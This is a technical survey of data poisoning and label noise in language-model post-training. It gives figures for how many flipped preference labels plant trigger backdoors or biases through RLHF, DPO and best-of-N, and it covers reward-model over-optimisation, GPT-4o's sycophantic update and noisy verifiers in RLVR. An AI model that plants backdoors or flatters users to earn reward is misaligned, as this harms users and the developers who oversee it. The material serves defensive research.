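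Zhang, He and colleagues explain that one example could correct a broad change because the main directions of the safety gradient were almost opposite to those of the harmful gradient and lay in a small subspace of the model's weights. The single refusal also removed a backdoor that made models comply when a trigger was present, even though the refusal contained no trigger. Backdoors planted in pretraining have often lasted much longer. This one may have been easier to remove because it depended on the same choice between refusing and complying that the refusal trained.

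The answer that training rewards seems to matter most. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reused 800 of the harmful examples that had made a model misaligned, but trained that model to match the word probabilities of a well-behaved teacher model. This reversed nearly all of the misalignment.

The speed of recovery is less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples seemed to restore a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. With those differences removed, repeated rounds of training could still move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

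The logistic arithmetic treats good and bad examples alike, which weakens the claim that late training is especially vulnerable to *bad* data. Once a model has learned to comply with harmful requests, a refusal becomes the surprising example and produces a large update too. Harmful fine-tuning therefore shows that some behaviours are easy to change with a small dataset that contains no opposing examples, but not that convergence gives errors an advantage over corrections.

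The reversal is not always complete. Wang and colleagues found that some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 updates. The model they retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one they retrained on secure code. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation, it passed the standard test almost perfectly. But when prompts asked for answers formatted as code, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts.

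That residue is small, but it can help an attacker because the developer may never test the context in which a hidden behaviour survives. An attacker who uses a fine-tuning service also trains the model after the developer has finished, so no correction follows unless the company adds one. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritise checking the data near the end of their own training runs.

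## How many bad preference labels does it take to mislead a model?

Corrupting preference labels usually gives an attacker less control than uploading fine-tuning examples, because a label only marks which of two answers is better, while a fine-tuning example contains the answer that the model will learn to copy. Published estimates of how many bad labels it takes to mislead a model range from 0.5% of the data to almost half. The low estimates come from attacks that used carefully chosen pairs tied to a trigger, and the high ones come from random labeling mistakes.

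### Two routes from a label to the policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a wrong label reaches the policy through the reward model. It affects the reward model's weights in the same way as the flipped labels in the earlier 1% example. The reward model then stays fixed and scores the policy's answers. This can dilute the error, because the reward model can reward a bad answer only if the policy writes one, and a policy that has learned to refuse seldom does. It can also amplify the error, because the reward model applies a mistaken preference to every answer it scores, so a few hundred labels can affect the rewards for a million answers.

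In DPO, a bad label affects the policy directly each time its pair is used in training. The policy doesn't have to generate the bad answer itself, because the pair already contains it. But no reward model applies the error to new answers, so the label's wider effect depends on how the policy generalises from that pair.

Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards avoids both routes. As *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out, it uses no preference labels that an attacker could corrupt, although its verifier can still make mistakes.

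### The reward model is easier to fool than the policy

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured the two steps of the reward-model route separately. They simulated a malicious annotator who wanted a trigger word to unlock harmful answers. They used about 42,500 public preference pairs in which annotators had picked the less harmful answer, and versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

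| Share of pairs poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 212 bad labels (0.5%) were enough to disrupt the reward model, and its accuracy on ordinary test data did not reveal the problem. When the trigger was present, accuracy was 42.5%, close to chance, so the model had mostly stopped recognising harm. With 5% of labels poisoned, it favoured the harmful answer in 72% of these pairs, and by wider margins.

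Rando and Tramèr then trained policies against these reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning method at the time. For both sizes of policy, the backdoor worked after one pass through the prompts only if at least 5% of the data was poisoned, ten times the share that disrupted the reward model. Poisoning less data weakens the reward for harmful answers. It also gives the policy fewer chances to earn that reward, because PPO reused the annotators' prompts, and at 0.5% only one in 200 contained the trigger.

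Running PPO for two passes, or poisoning only conversations about a single topic, murder, lowered the requirement to 3%. The policy saw more triggered prompts in two passes at 3% than in one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen, unlike in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. A likely reason is that extra PPO passes can't strengthen the error the reward model has learned.

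### When selection amplifies a small bias

Other attacks from the same period show the second step enlarging an error. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset so that a model with 7 billion parameters would write longer answers, which take more computation to produce. The reward model changed modestly, scoring the longer answer higher in 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5%. After PPO, however, the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86, and the poisoned policy wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73.1% of prompts.

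A reward model with no overall preference for length could still have this effect because the longer answer in this dataset was probably often the less safe one. The model could score the longer answer higher about half the time and still reward length among equally safe answers. The effect also depended on which labels were flipped. When the researchers flipped a random 5% from the pairs where the shorter answer had won, the policy wrote longer answers on only 57.1% of prompts.

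Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, used a simpler training method called best-of-N. For each prompt, the policy generates 32 answers, the reward model picks the best, and the policy trains on the winners. To make the model praise or criticise one of six targets, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, the researchers added their own preference pairs to two public datasets. These pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other. An attack succeeded if the intended opinion became more common and appeared in at least a tenth of the top-ranked answers. After three rounds, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts to plant praise, the praise appeared in at least 95% of the top-ranked answers.

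If a share p of the policy's answers contains the wanted opinion, the chance that at least one of 32 answers contains it is 1 − (1 − p)³², which is 28% for p = 1% and 81% for p = 5%. A reward model that always picked such an answer would raise the share from 1% to 28% in one round of selection and to nearly 100% in the next. Real reward models are less consistent. In the experiments, every attack succeeded if more than 5.3% of the policy's answers contained the wanted opinion before the first round.

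The 1% figure understates what the attackers needed, because they also poisoned 5.1% of the supervised fine-tuning data for that dataset. To separate the two effects, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank the poisoned policies' answers. It picked few of the answers the attackers wanted until those made up most of the 32 candidates, so the poisoned reward model caused much of the shift toward them in the early rounds.

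### Does direct preference optimisation need only 0.5%?

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, reported that 0.5% poison was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, against at least 4% through PPO. They used the same data as Rando and Tramèr, so 0.5% was again about 212 pairs. But the low figure depended on which pairs the attacker flipped and how long training lasted. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5 when the trigger was present:

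| Poison | How the attacker chose the pairs | After 2 passes | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | At random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5% | By influence | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4% | At random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 4% | By influence | 4.18 | 4.24 |

After five passes, poisoning a well-chosen 0.5% of the pairs did about as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. Poisoning 0.5% had almost no effect after two passes, no matter how the attacker chose the pairs.

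The researchers found influential pairs by training a clean DPO model on the whole dataset and ranking the pairs by the margins it had learned. Few real attackers could do this for a company's private model, and the ranking doesn't transfer well to other models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either.

The comparison with PPO is also weaker than it looks. Pathmanathan and colleagues give Rando and Tramèr's threshold as "at least 4%" in their abstract and as 3–4% in the text. Rando and Tramèr themselves reported at least 5% for a general backdoor, and 3% only with a second pass or a single topic. They also ran PPO for one pass in most experiments, whereas the best DPO result at 0.5% took five passes. The experiments show that a determined attacker can poison DPO with few labels, but not that DPO by itself cuts the number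 of labels needed tenfold.

The effectiveness of flipping wide-margin pairs fits the earlier logistic calculation, in which a flipped label has a stronger effect as the margin grows. The advantage of flipping these pairs should therefore grow as the policy learns from the clean ones, and at 0.5% it did grow between the second pass and the fifth. However, each pass also repeated the bad pairs, and that repetition alone could explain the growth.

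The poisoned pairs' effect on training also shrank over time. In a Mistral model trained with 5% poisoned data, removing the 10% of the data with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing low-loss pairs caught about 60% of the influential ones, which suggests that the policy had already learned them.

Misleading a model without a trigger takes far more bad labels. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by influence, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which leaves the labels with no information about which answer is better.

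A newer experiment suggests that DPO can dilute errors as well. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a single pass of DPO. A Pythia model then preferred the attacker's answer on 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, and a Qwen model on 99.6%, but on new prompts the attack success rate was only 30% for Pythia and 7% for Qwen. The paper suggests this is because DPO trains a relative preference. A model can widen the gap between two answers by making the good one less likely, without making the bad one likely enough to appear.

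These thresholds also depend on what each study counts as success. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark of preference poisoning, found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and its effect. If so, each doubling of the share adds about the same amount of harm, and there is no natural point at which an attack begins to work.

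### What sets the price of an attack?

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many preference pairs an attacker would need to add to a clean dataset for training to produce a chosen target policy. They assume the attacker knows everything about the training process. For training that uses a reward model, they also assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features.

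At the target, the planted pairs have to hold the weights in place against the clean data. Suppose the reward model ranks a planted pair the way the attacker wants, with margin x. The pair then pushes with strength σ(−x), and its contribution to holding the target is

x × σ(−x) = x / (1 + exp(x)).

This is small when x is small, because the pair has little to do with the target. It is also small when x is large, because the reward model has already learned the pair and the push has faded. The maximum is about 0.278, at x ≈ 1.28. The number of planted pairs that suffices is therefore

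pull of the clean data at the target / 0.278,

where the pull also includes a penalty that training places on large weights.

Suppose a single weight decides a preference, and the attacker wants to move it from positive to −1, where the reward model gives the better answer a probability of 27%. Each clean pair that affects the weight pulls it back with strength σ(1) = 0.73, and each planted pair pushes it down with strength 0.278. Ignoring the penalty, the attacker therefore needs 0.73 / 0.278, or about 2.6 planted pairs for each clean pair that affects the weight. If every clean pair does, the attack is impractical because the planted pairs must outnumber the clean dataset 2.6 to 1. If 1% do, planted pairs equal to 2.6% of the dataset are enough. If none do, as with a rare trigger, the attacker only has to overcome the penalty.

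As with poisoned pretraining text, the share of bad labels therefore matters only when adding clean data also adds examples that counteract the bad ones. Otherwise, a fixed number of bad labels can mislead a model at any scale.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues proved a minimum. With n clean pairs, the attacker needs at least roughly

(λ / 0.278) × (D − s)² − n

planted ones, where λ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the starting policy, D is the distance between the starting and target policies' weights, and s is a tolerance for missing the target. The cost grows with the square of the distance. They conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to the reward-model route, the further the attacker wants to move the policy.

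This attack is very different from the one Pathmanathan and colleagues studied, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. The theoretical attacker sets the policy's behaviour everywhere, whereas a backdoor changes it only when a trigger appears. The bound is also of little use for large datasets, because subtracting n can make it negative. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites the theory as showing that misleading a model may take a large planted set. For reward models, though, the main theorems give a number of planted labels that is sufficient, and fewer might also work.

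Recent theoretical work studies attackers who can only flip existing labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO meant to withstand a limited number of such flips. A later section discusses these and other robust losses.

### Why random mistakes do less harm

Accidental errors are far more common than attacks, and models tolerate many of them. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) added three kinds of noise to the labels for two tasks. Below 30% noise, another ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons, and training made it worse only at 50%.

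A rough calculation shows the same pattern. Suppose careful annotators choose the better of two similar answers 60% of the time and the worse one 40% of the time, a lead of 20 percentage points. If a share e of the labels are then flipped at random, the lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed to detect a lead is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a smaller lead takes more labels to detect.

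| Labels flipped at random | Remaining lead | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 1 |
| 10% | 16 points | 1.6 |
| 30% | 8 points | 6 |
| 40% | 4 points | 25 |
| 45% | 2 points | 100 |

If a developer has six times as many labels as the task requires, 30% noise would have little effect, but 40% would cause serious problems.

Targeted flips are much more damaging because they don't spread out and cancel. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, compared the two directly using reward models built on Llama 3.2 and about 102,000 preference pairs. They used the reward model's internal features to find the pairs that taught it most about safety, then flipped those labels. No trigger was involved. The smaller reward model, with 1 billion parameters, originally scored 92.3 on a safety benchmark:

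| Labels flipped | Random flips: safety score | Targeted flips: safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 |

About 500 targeted flips did more damage than 5,000 random ones. The targeted flips hardly affected the same model's score on ordinary chat, which went from 89.4 before any flips to 91.3 at the highest dose. Shi and colleagues did not train a policy against these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the damage would have carried over to one. Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that some of it would not have.

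An average accuracy score can hide this kind of damage. Entezami and Naseh imagined a malicious training platform that flips labels only on pairs related to hate speech (*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, 2025). Flipping all of those labels lowered a small reward model's overall accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1%, and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. A developer could easily mistake drops of that size for an ordinary bad run.

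### Errors that grow as the policy improves

An imperfect reward model can mislead a policy even without bad labels, and the harm can grow the longer the policy trains against it. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true reward, used it to label the pairs for training smaller reward models, and then trained policies against the smaller models. None of the labels were flipped, so the smaller models' errors came from their limited size and data.

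They found that the true reward first rose and then fell, closely following the formula

true reward = d × (a − b log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and the starting one, which measures how differently they distribute probability over answers. The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and the starting policy's true reward is set to zero. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies that true reward rises infinitely steeply.

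To find the peak, differentiate with respect to d. The slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

The slope keeps falling as d grows, so this is a maximum, and the true reward there is b × exp(a/b − 1). The improvement is gone by d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times as far from the start as the maximum. Beyond that, the policy is worse than before training, even while the reward model's score keeps rising.

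Larger reward models had a smaller b but about the same a. The table uses made-up values, with a = 1, to show the effect of a modest difference in b.

| Distance d | True reward, b = 0.4 | True reward, b = 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 1.35 | −0.32 | 1.66 |

The worse reward model does no harm at first but a great deal later in training. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This means d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, so the table, read from top to bottom, approximately follows a run over time.

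This is close to the report's hypothesis, although the reasons may differ. The policy may use up the easy ways of earning reward by writing better answers, which leaves the reward model's mistakes as the main source of further gains. Or it may start to write answers unlike any in the preference data, where the reward model is less reliable. Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation for the eventual decline in true reward. They showed that simple noise would not cause this decline, because if the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, pushing the score up would still raise the true reward, only by less than the score suggests.

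Penalizing divergence acted like stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward at a given divergence, though this result may depend on the training settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much preference data improved the true reward substantially, but training for four passes on the same data did not improve it.

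*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Over-optimisation therefore still occurs in these methods, even though they do not train a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable reward depends on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 study had not managed to describe cleanly. For M comparisons and an allowed divergence of K, the gain in reward grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)). Optimising beyond a divergence of about log M brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The gain grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise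 it by about 40%.

The same pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. That noise was most likely to flip pairs whose answers were almost equally good, so it was milder than flipping a third of the labels uniformly at random. Aouad and colleagues tested only methods that select or reweight a fixed policy's answers, and they left training a policy to future work.

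### Flattery as a preference error

Honest feedback can mislead a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

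This happened without anyone flipping a label. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may be reporting a genuine preference. But if many users do so, the errors all favor flattery, which makes them more like targeted flips than random noise, and the policy can learn to flatter. The results of OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, just as Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models passed ordinary tests. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

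### Does it matter when the bad labels arrive?

None of these studies varies when bad labels arrive within preference training. They mix poisoned examples throughout the data and vary the proportion of them, how they are selected, or the number of training passes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* comes closest, but it covers poisoning at different stages of the pipeline, not at different points within a stage.

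The earlier arithmetic predicts a small effect for DPO. In a short run that reaches an average margin of 1, a flipped label's gradient weight is only about 1.5 times as large at the end as at the start.

The reward-model route could be more sensitive to timing if the developer collects labels in several rounds and trains a new reward model on the policy's latest answers each time. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds changes the true reward to d × (a − b log(d/k)). The true reward then peaks k times further out, so fresh labels let the policy improve for longer. But the last round's labels also apply to kinds of answers that few earlier labels cover. A bad label in that round would be offset by fewer clean ones and would shape the reward for the policy's final updates.

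## Does a verifier's random error matter more as the model improves?

In RLVR, a verifier replaces the annotator or the reward model, and it also makes mistakes. Suppose that throughout training it randomly rejects 2% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. As the model improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, so right answers make up a growing share of the rejections.

Out of 1,000 answers from a model that is right half the time, the verifier rejects 490 wrong answers and 10 right ones. If the model is right 99% of the time, the verifier rejects about 10 wrong answers and 20 right ones.

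| Model's accuracy | Rejected answers that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 67% | 0.02% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.002% |

As the model improves, the verifier's acceptances therefore become more trustworthy and its rejections less trustworthy. "Late" here means near convergence on a particular prompt, which can happen at any point in the run.

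### A lone rejection in a group of sixteen

GRPO gives extra weight to rare rejections because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the verifier rejects 8 of 16 answers, each rejected answer has an advantage of −1 and each accepted one +1. If it rejects only one, the standard deviation is smaller, so that answer gets −3.87 and the other fifteen get +0.26 each. With the verifier above and a model that is right 99% of the time, about 30% of groups contain exactly one rejection. In two thirds of those groups, the rejected answer is correct, and GRPO penalizes it more strongly than it rewards any of the others.

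On a prompt that the model always answers correctly, a perfect verifier would give every answer the same reward, so training on that prompt would not change the model. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, 28% of the groups for that prompt contain at least one rejection, and every rejection is a mistake.

Some developers drop groups whose answers all have the same reward, as Gupta and Joshi describe for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Replacing these groups with samples from other prompts makes better use of each batch. On solved prompts, however, this removes the groups the verifier marked correctly and keeps those with a marking error. Suppose the model has solved half of the prompts and is right half the time on the rest. With a perfect verifier, this filter would remove all the solved prompts. With 2% false negatives, solved prompts still make up 22% of the refilled batch, and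 the model can learn nothing useful from those groups.

### Why the average update still points the right way

Late RLVR is less fragile than these examples suggest if the verifier's errors are random. Every right answer is then equally likely to be rejected, so on a solved prompt the pushes for and against right answers cancel over many groups, and the errors add noise without moving the model in any consistent direction. The verifier also rejects 98% of wrong answers, so training still pushes against them. For the model that is right 99% of the time, the average advantage in a large group is about +0.06 for a right answer and −5.6 for a wrong one.

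In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theory of how a model's error changes under GRPO. The change depends on Youden's J, the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the example, J is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, the average update makes right answers more likely, whatever the model's accuracy. When J is zero, the update has no average direction, and when J is negative, training makes the model worse.

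Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly, t the training time and η the learning rate. The equation is

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p(1 − p) arises because the model learns by comparing right answers with wrong ones, and it rarely produces both when p is close to 0 or 1. The other arises because probabilities near 0 or 1 change little for a given change in the model's internal scores. The clean signal therefore fades in reinforcement learning too, and learning slows down on nearly solved prompts even with a perfect verifier. The error falls about 127 times more slowly at 99% accuracy than at 50%.

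### How false negatives slow the last improvements

The equation also shows how verifier errors affect the end of training. Let q be the share of answers the verifier accepts, so σ = √(q(1 − q)). Near the end, p is small, so (1 − p)² is close to 1 and can be ignored.

If the verifier makes no false negatives, it rejects only wrong answers, and the share it rejects is Jp. This makes σ approximately √(Jp), and the equation becomes

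dp/dt ≈ −η√J × p^(3/2), with the solution p ≈ 4 / (J η²t²).

If it has a false-negative rate f, it keeps rejecting right answers however good the model becomes. The standard deviation then levels off at √(f(1 − f)) instead of shrinking towards zero, and

dp/dt ≈ −ηJp² / √(f(1 − f)), with the solution p ≈ √(f(1 − f)) / (Jηt).

So the remaining error falls as 1/t² without false negatives but only as 1/t with them. For a verifier with 10% false negatives and no false positives, J is 0.9 and σ levels off at 0.3, so the error is about 1/(3ηt). Gupta and Joshi report rates close to these for one rule-based checker on a set of maths problems.

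| Learning rate × time | Error with a perfect verifier | Error with 10% false negatives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.33% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 0.033% | 83 |

Both errors go to zero, so Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not the outcome. They say noise lengthens training by a fixed factor, with a J of 0.5 roughly doubling the time needed. (Their printed formula for this appears to be inverted, since it has the ratio of noisy to clean speed growing as J shrinks.) But their main equation implies a fixed factor near the end of training only if the verifier makes no false negatives. With false negatives, the slowdown keeps getting worse.

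That growing gap depends on an assumption that real training does not meet, however. The equation describes very large groups, in which a perfect verifier lets the advantage of a rare wrong answer grow without limit as the model improves. In a group of 16 it can't go beyond −3.87. If we calculate the average update for groups of 16 directly, with random errors, the cost of false negatives levels off:

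| Model's accuracy | 10% false negatives, very large groups | 10% false negatives, groups of 16 | 10% false positives, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 69% | 75% | 92% |
| 99% | 29% | 67% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 9% | 66% | 90% |

The percentages give the learning speed relative to a perfect verifier. Random false negatives matter more as the model improves, but at this group size they never reduce the speed by much more than a third. Smaller groups also make individual updates noisier. Rad and colleagues estimate that this noise shrinks with the square root of the group size.

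Noise can also lower the final accuracy if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as many recipes do. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A smaller J weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy settles closer to the starting model, and longer training doesn't help. Gupta and Joshi describe one study with such a penalty and a fixed training length in which random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study also left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each policy change. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training setup.

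### Experiments with flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each setting five times, with groups of eight answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
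|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. Training lasted only two passes through the data, too short to tell whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. The collapse in the last row is more severe than a slightly negative J would suggest. A possible reason is that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, adding false negatives.

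With J at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their tail formulas, but those formulas imply the opposite, since false negatives slow the tail from 1/t² to 1/t. The tail formulas don't apply to a model that is still wrong on about four problems in five. At 13% accuracy, their main equation implies that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives, or 1.25 times as fast if we recalculate for groups of eight. When most answers are wrong, a verifier with many false positives accepts so many wrong answers that an accepted right answer no longer stands out. When most answers are right, false negatives similarly keep rejected wrong answers from standing out. The more harmful type of random error therefore changes as the model improves, from false positives on hard prompts to false negatives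 on nearly solved ones.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a model could tolerate even more noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems with PPO and reversed the reward of every answer for a random 40% of questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50% flips, where J is zero, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed at 30% flips. J is still 0.4 at that level, so J alone does not predict whether a real training run will succeed.

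Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all of a question's answers together because they expected flips of single answers to slow learning without affecting the final result much. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two methods and found that single flips did more harm. They trained two models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, then scored them on 90 other problems by the share of unit tests their programs passed. The table gives the final scores with 10% of rewards flipped.

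| What was flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Whole groups | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Single answers | 86.3 | 83.5 |

Whole-group flips have so little effect because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so if 10% of groups are flipped, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. On a solved prompt, flipping all sixteen rewards has no effect, because the rewards are still identical and every advantage stays at zero. Flipping only one of them gives that answer an advantage of −3.87, as in the earlier example. This argument does not carry over directly to the experiments of Lv and colleagues, which used PPO, because PPO compares each answer with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average.

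As the share of whole-group flips rose, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of the clean result up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These averages are imprecise, and at 20% flips the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The experiment also left intact the reward's penalty for failing to produce a code block, so the model could learn the correct format however noisy the test results were. The single-answer results come from only one or two runs per model.

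Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but that test can't show which is worse because each error again affected a whole group. A false negative set every reward in the group to 0 and a false positive set every reward to 1, so the model learned nothing from the group in either case. Real errors probably fall somewhere between fully independent and shared by the whole group. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, verifier failures on eight answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, though part of this may reflect the prompt's difficulty.

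### Wrong answer keys

An incorrect answer key causes a much more persistent error than a random flip. Even if the verifier compares answers with the key perfectly, it rejects the right answer every time the prompt comes up and accepts any wrong answer that matches the key. On that prompt, J is zero if the model never gives the matching answer and negative if it sometimes does. The average J over all prompts can still be well above zero.

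Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested such errors with 12,769 maths problems whose answer keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong. An earlier study had used the same set as an example of completely incorrect labels, but 16.4% of the keys were right or could not be ruled out. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had missed an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang removed these problems and trained the same model on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys, 10 points lower on the harder AIME competition, and 8.5 points lower on a third test. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

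Averaged over the benchmarks, training with 10% wrong keys lowered scores by 1.5 points, and training with 100% wrong keys lowered them by 9.8. When half the keys were wrong, DAPO and four other modified algorithms did little better than ordinary GRPO. DAPO drops groups of sampled answers that all receive the same reward, but this removes a mislabelled prompt only if the model never produces the keyed answer, and these wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give.

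Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a public dataset of questions paired with database queries and found mistakes in 62% of them. They trained five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and corrected examples. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the originals.

Gupta and Joshi point out that these results don't contradict the experiments with random flips, because the errors are different. Later attempts at similar problems usually outweigh a random flip on one attempt, but a wrong answer key pushes the model in the same direction every time, much as coordinated poison does.

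### Do wrong keys do more harm late in the run?

In Zhu and Kang's experiments, AIME scores began to fall after about 400 of 600 updates when half the answer keys were wrong, while the model trained on correct keys was still improving. When every key was wrong, average accuracy peaked near update 200 and then declined. The share of wrong keys was constant in each run, so these declines look like evidence that bad labels do more harm later in training.

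Repetition could also explain it. Each pass through the data took about 200 updates, so the model trained on entirely wrong keys began to decline about when it started seeing the same keys again. The AIME scores also come from only 60 problems, from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, so a few problems can move them by several points.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with wrong answer keys for half the prompts and measured how often the model's most common answer to a training prompt was actually right. Early on, this accuracy rose at similar speeds on correctly and incorrectly labelled prompts. Later it kept rising on the correctly labelled prompts, while accuracy on the mislabelled ones fell behind. Liu, Razavian and colleagues saw a similar sequence in their image classifiers.

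The explanation is that what the model learns from one problem helps with others. Yang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that correct answers to mislabelled prompts become more likely early in training as long as the share of wrong keys is below

γC / (γC + W).

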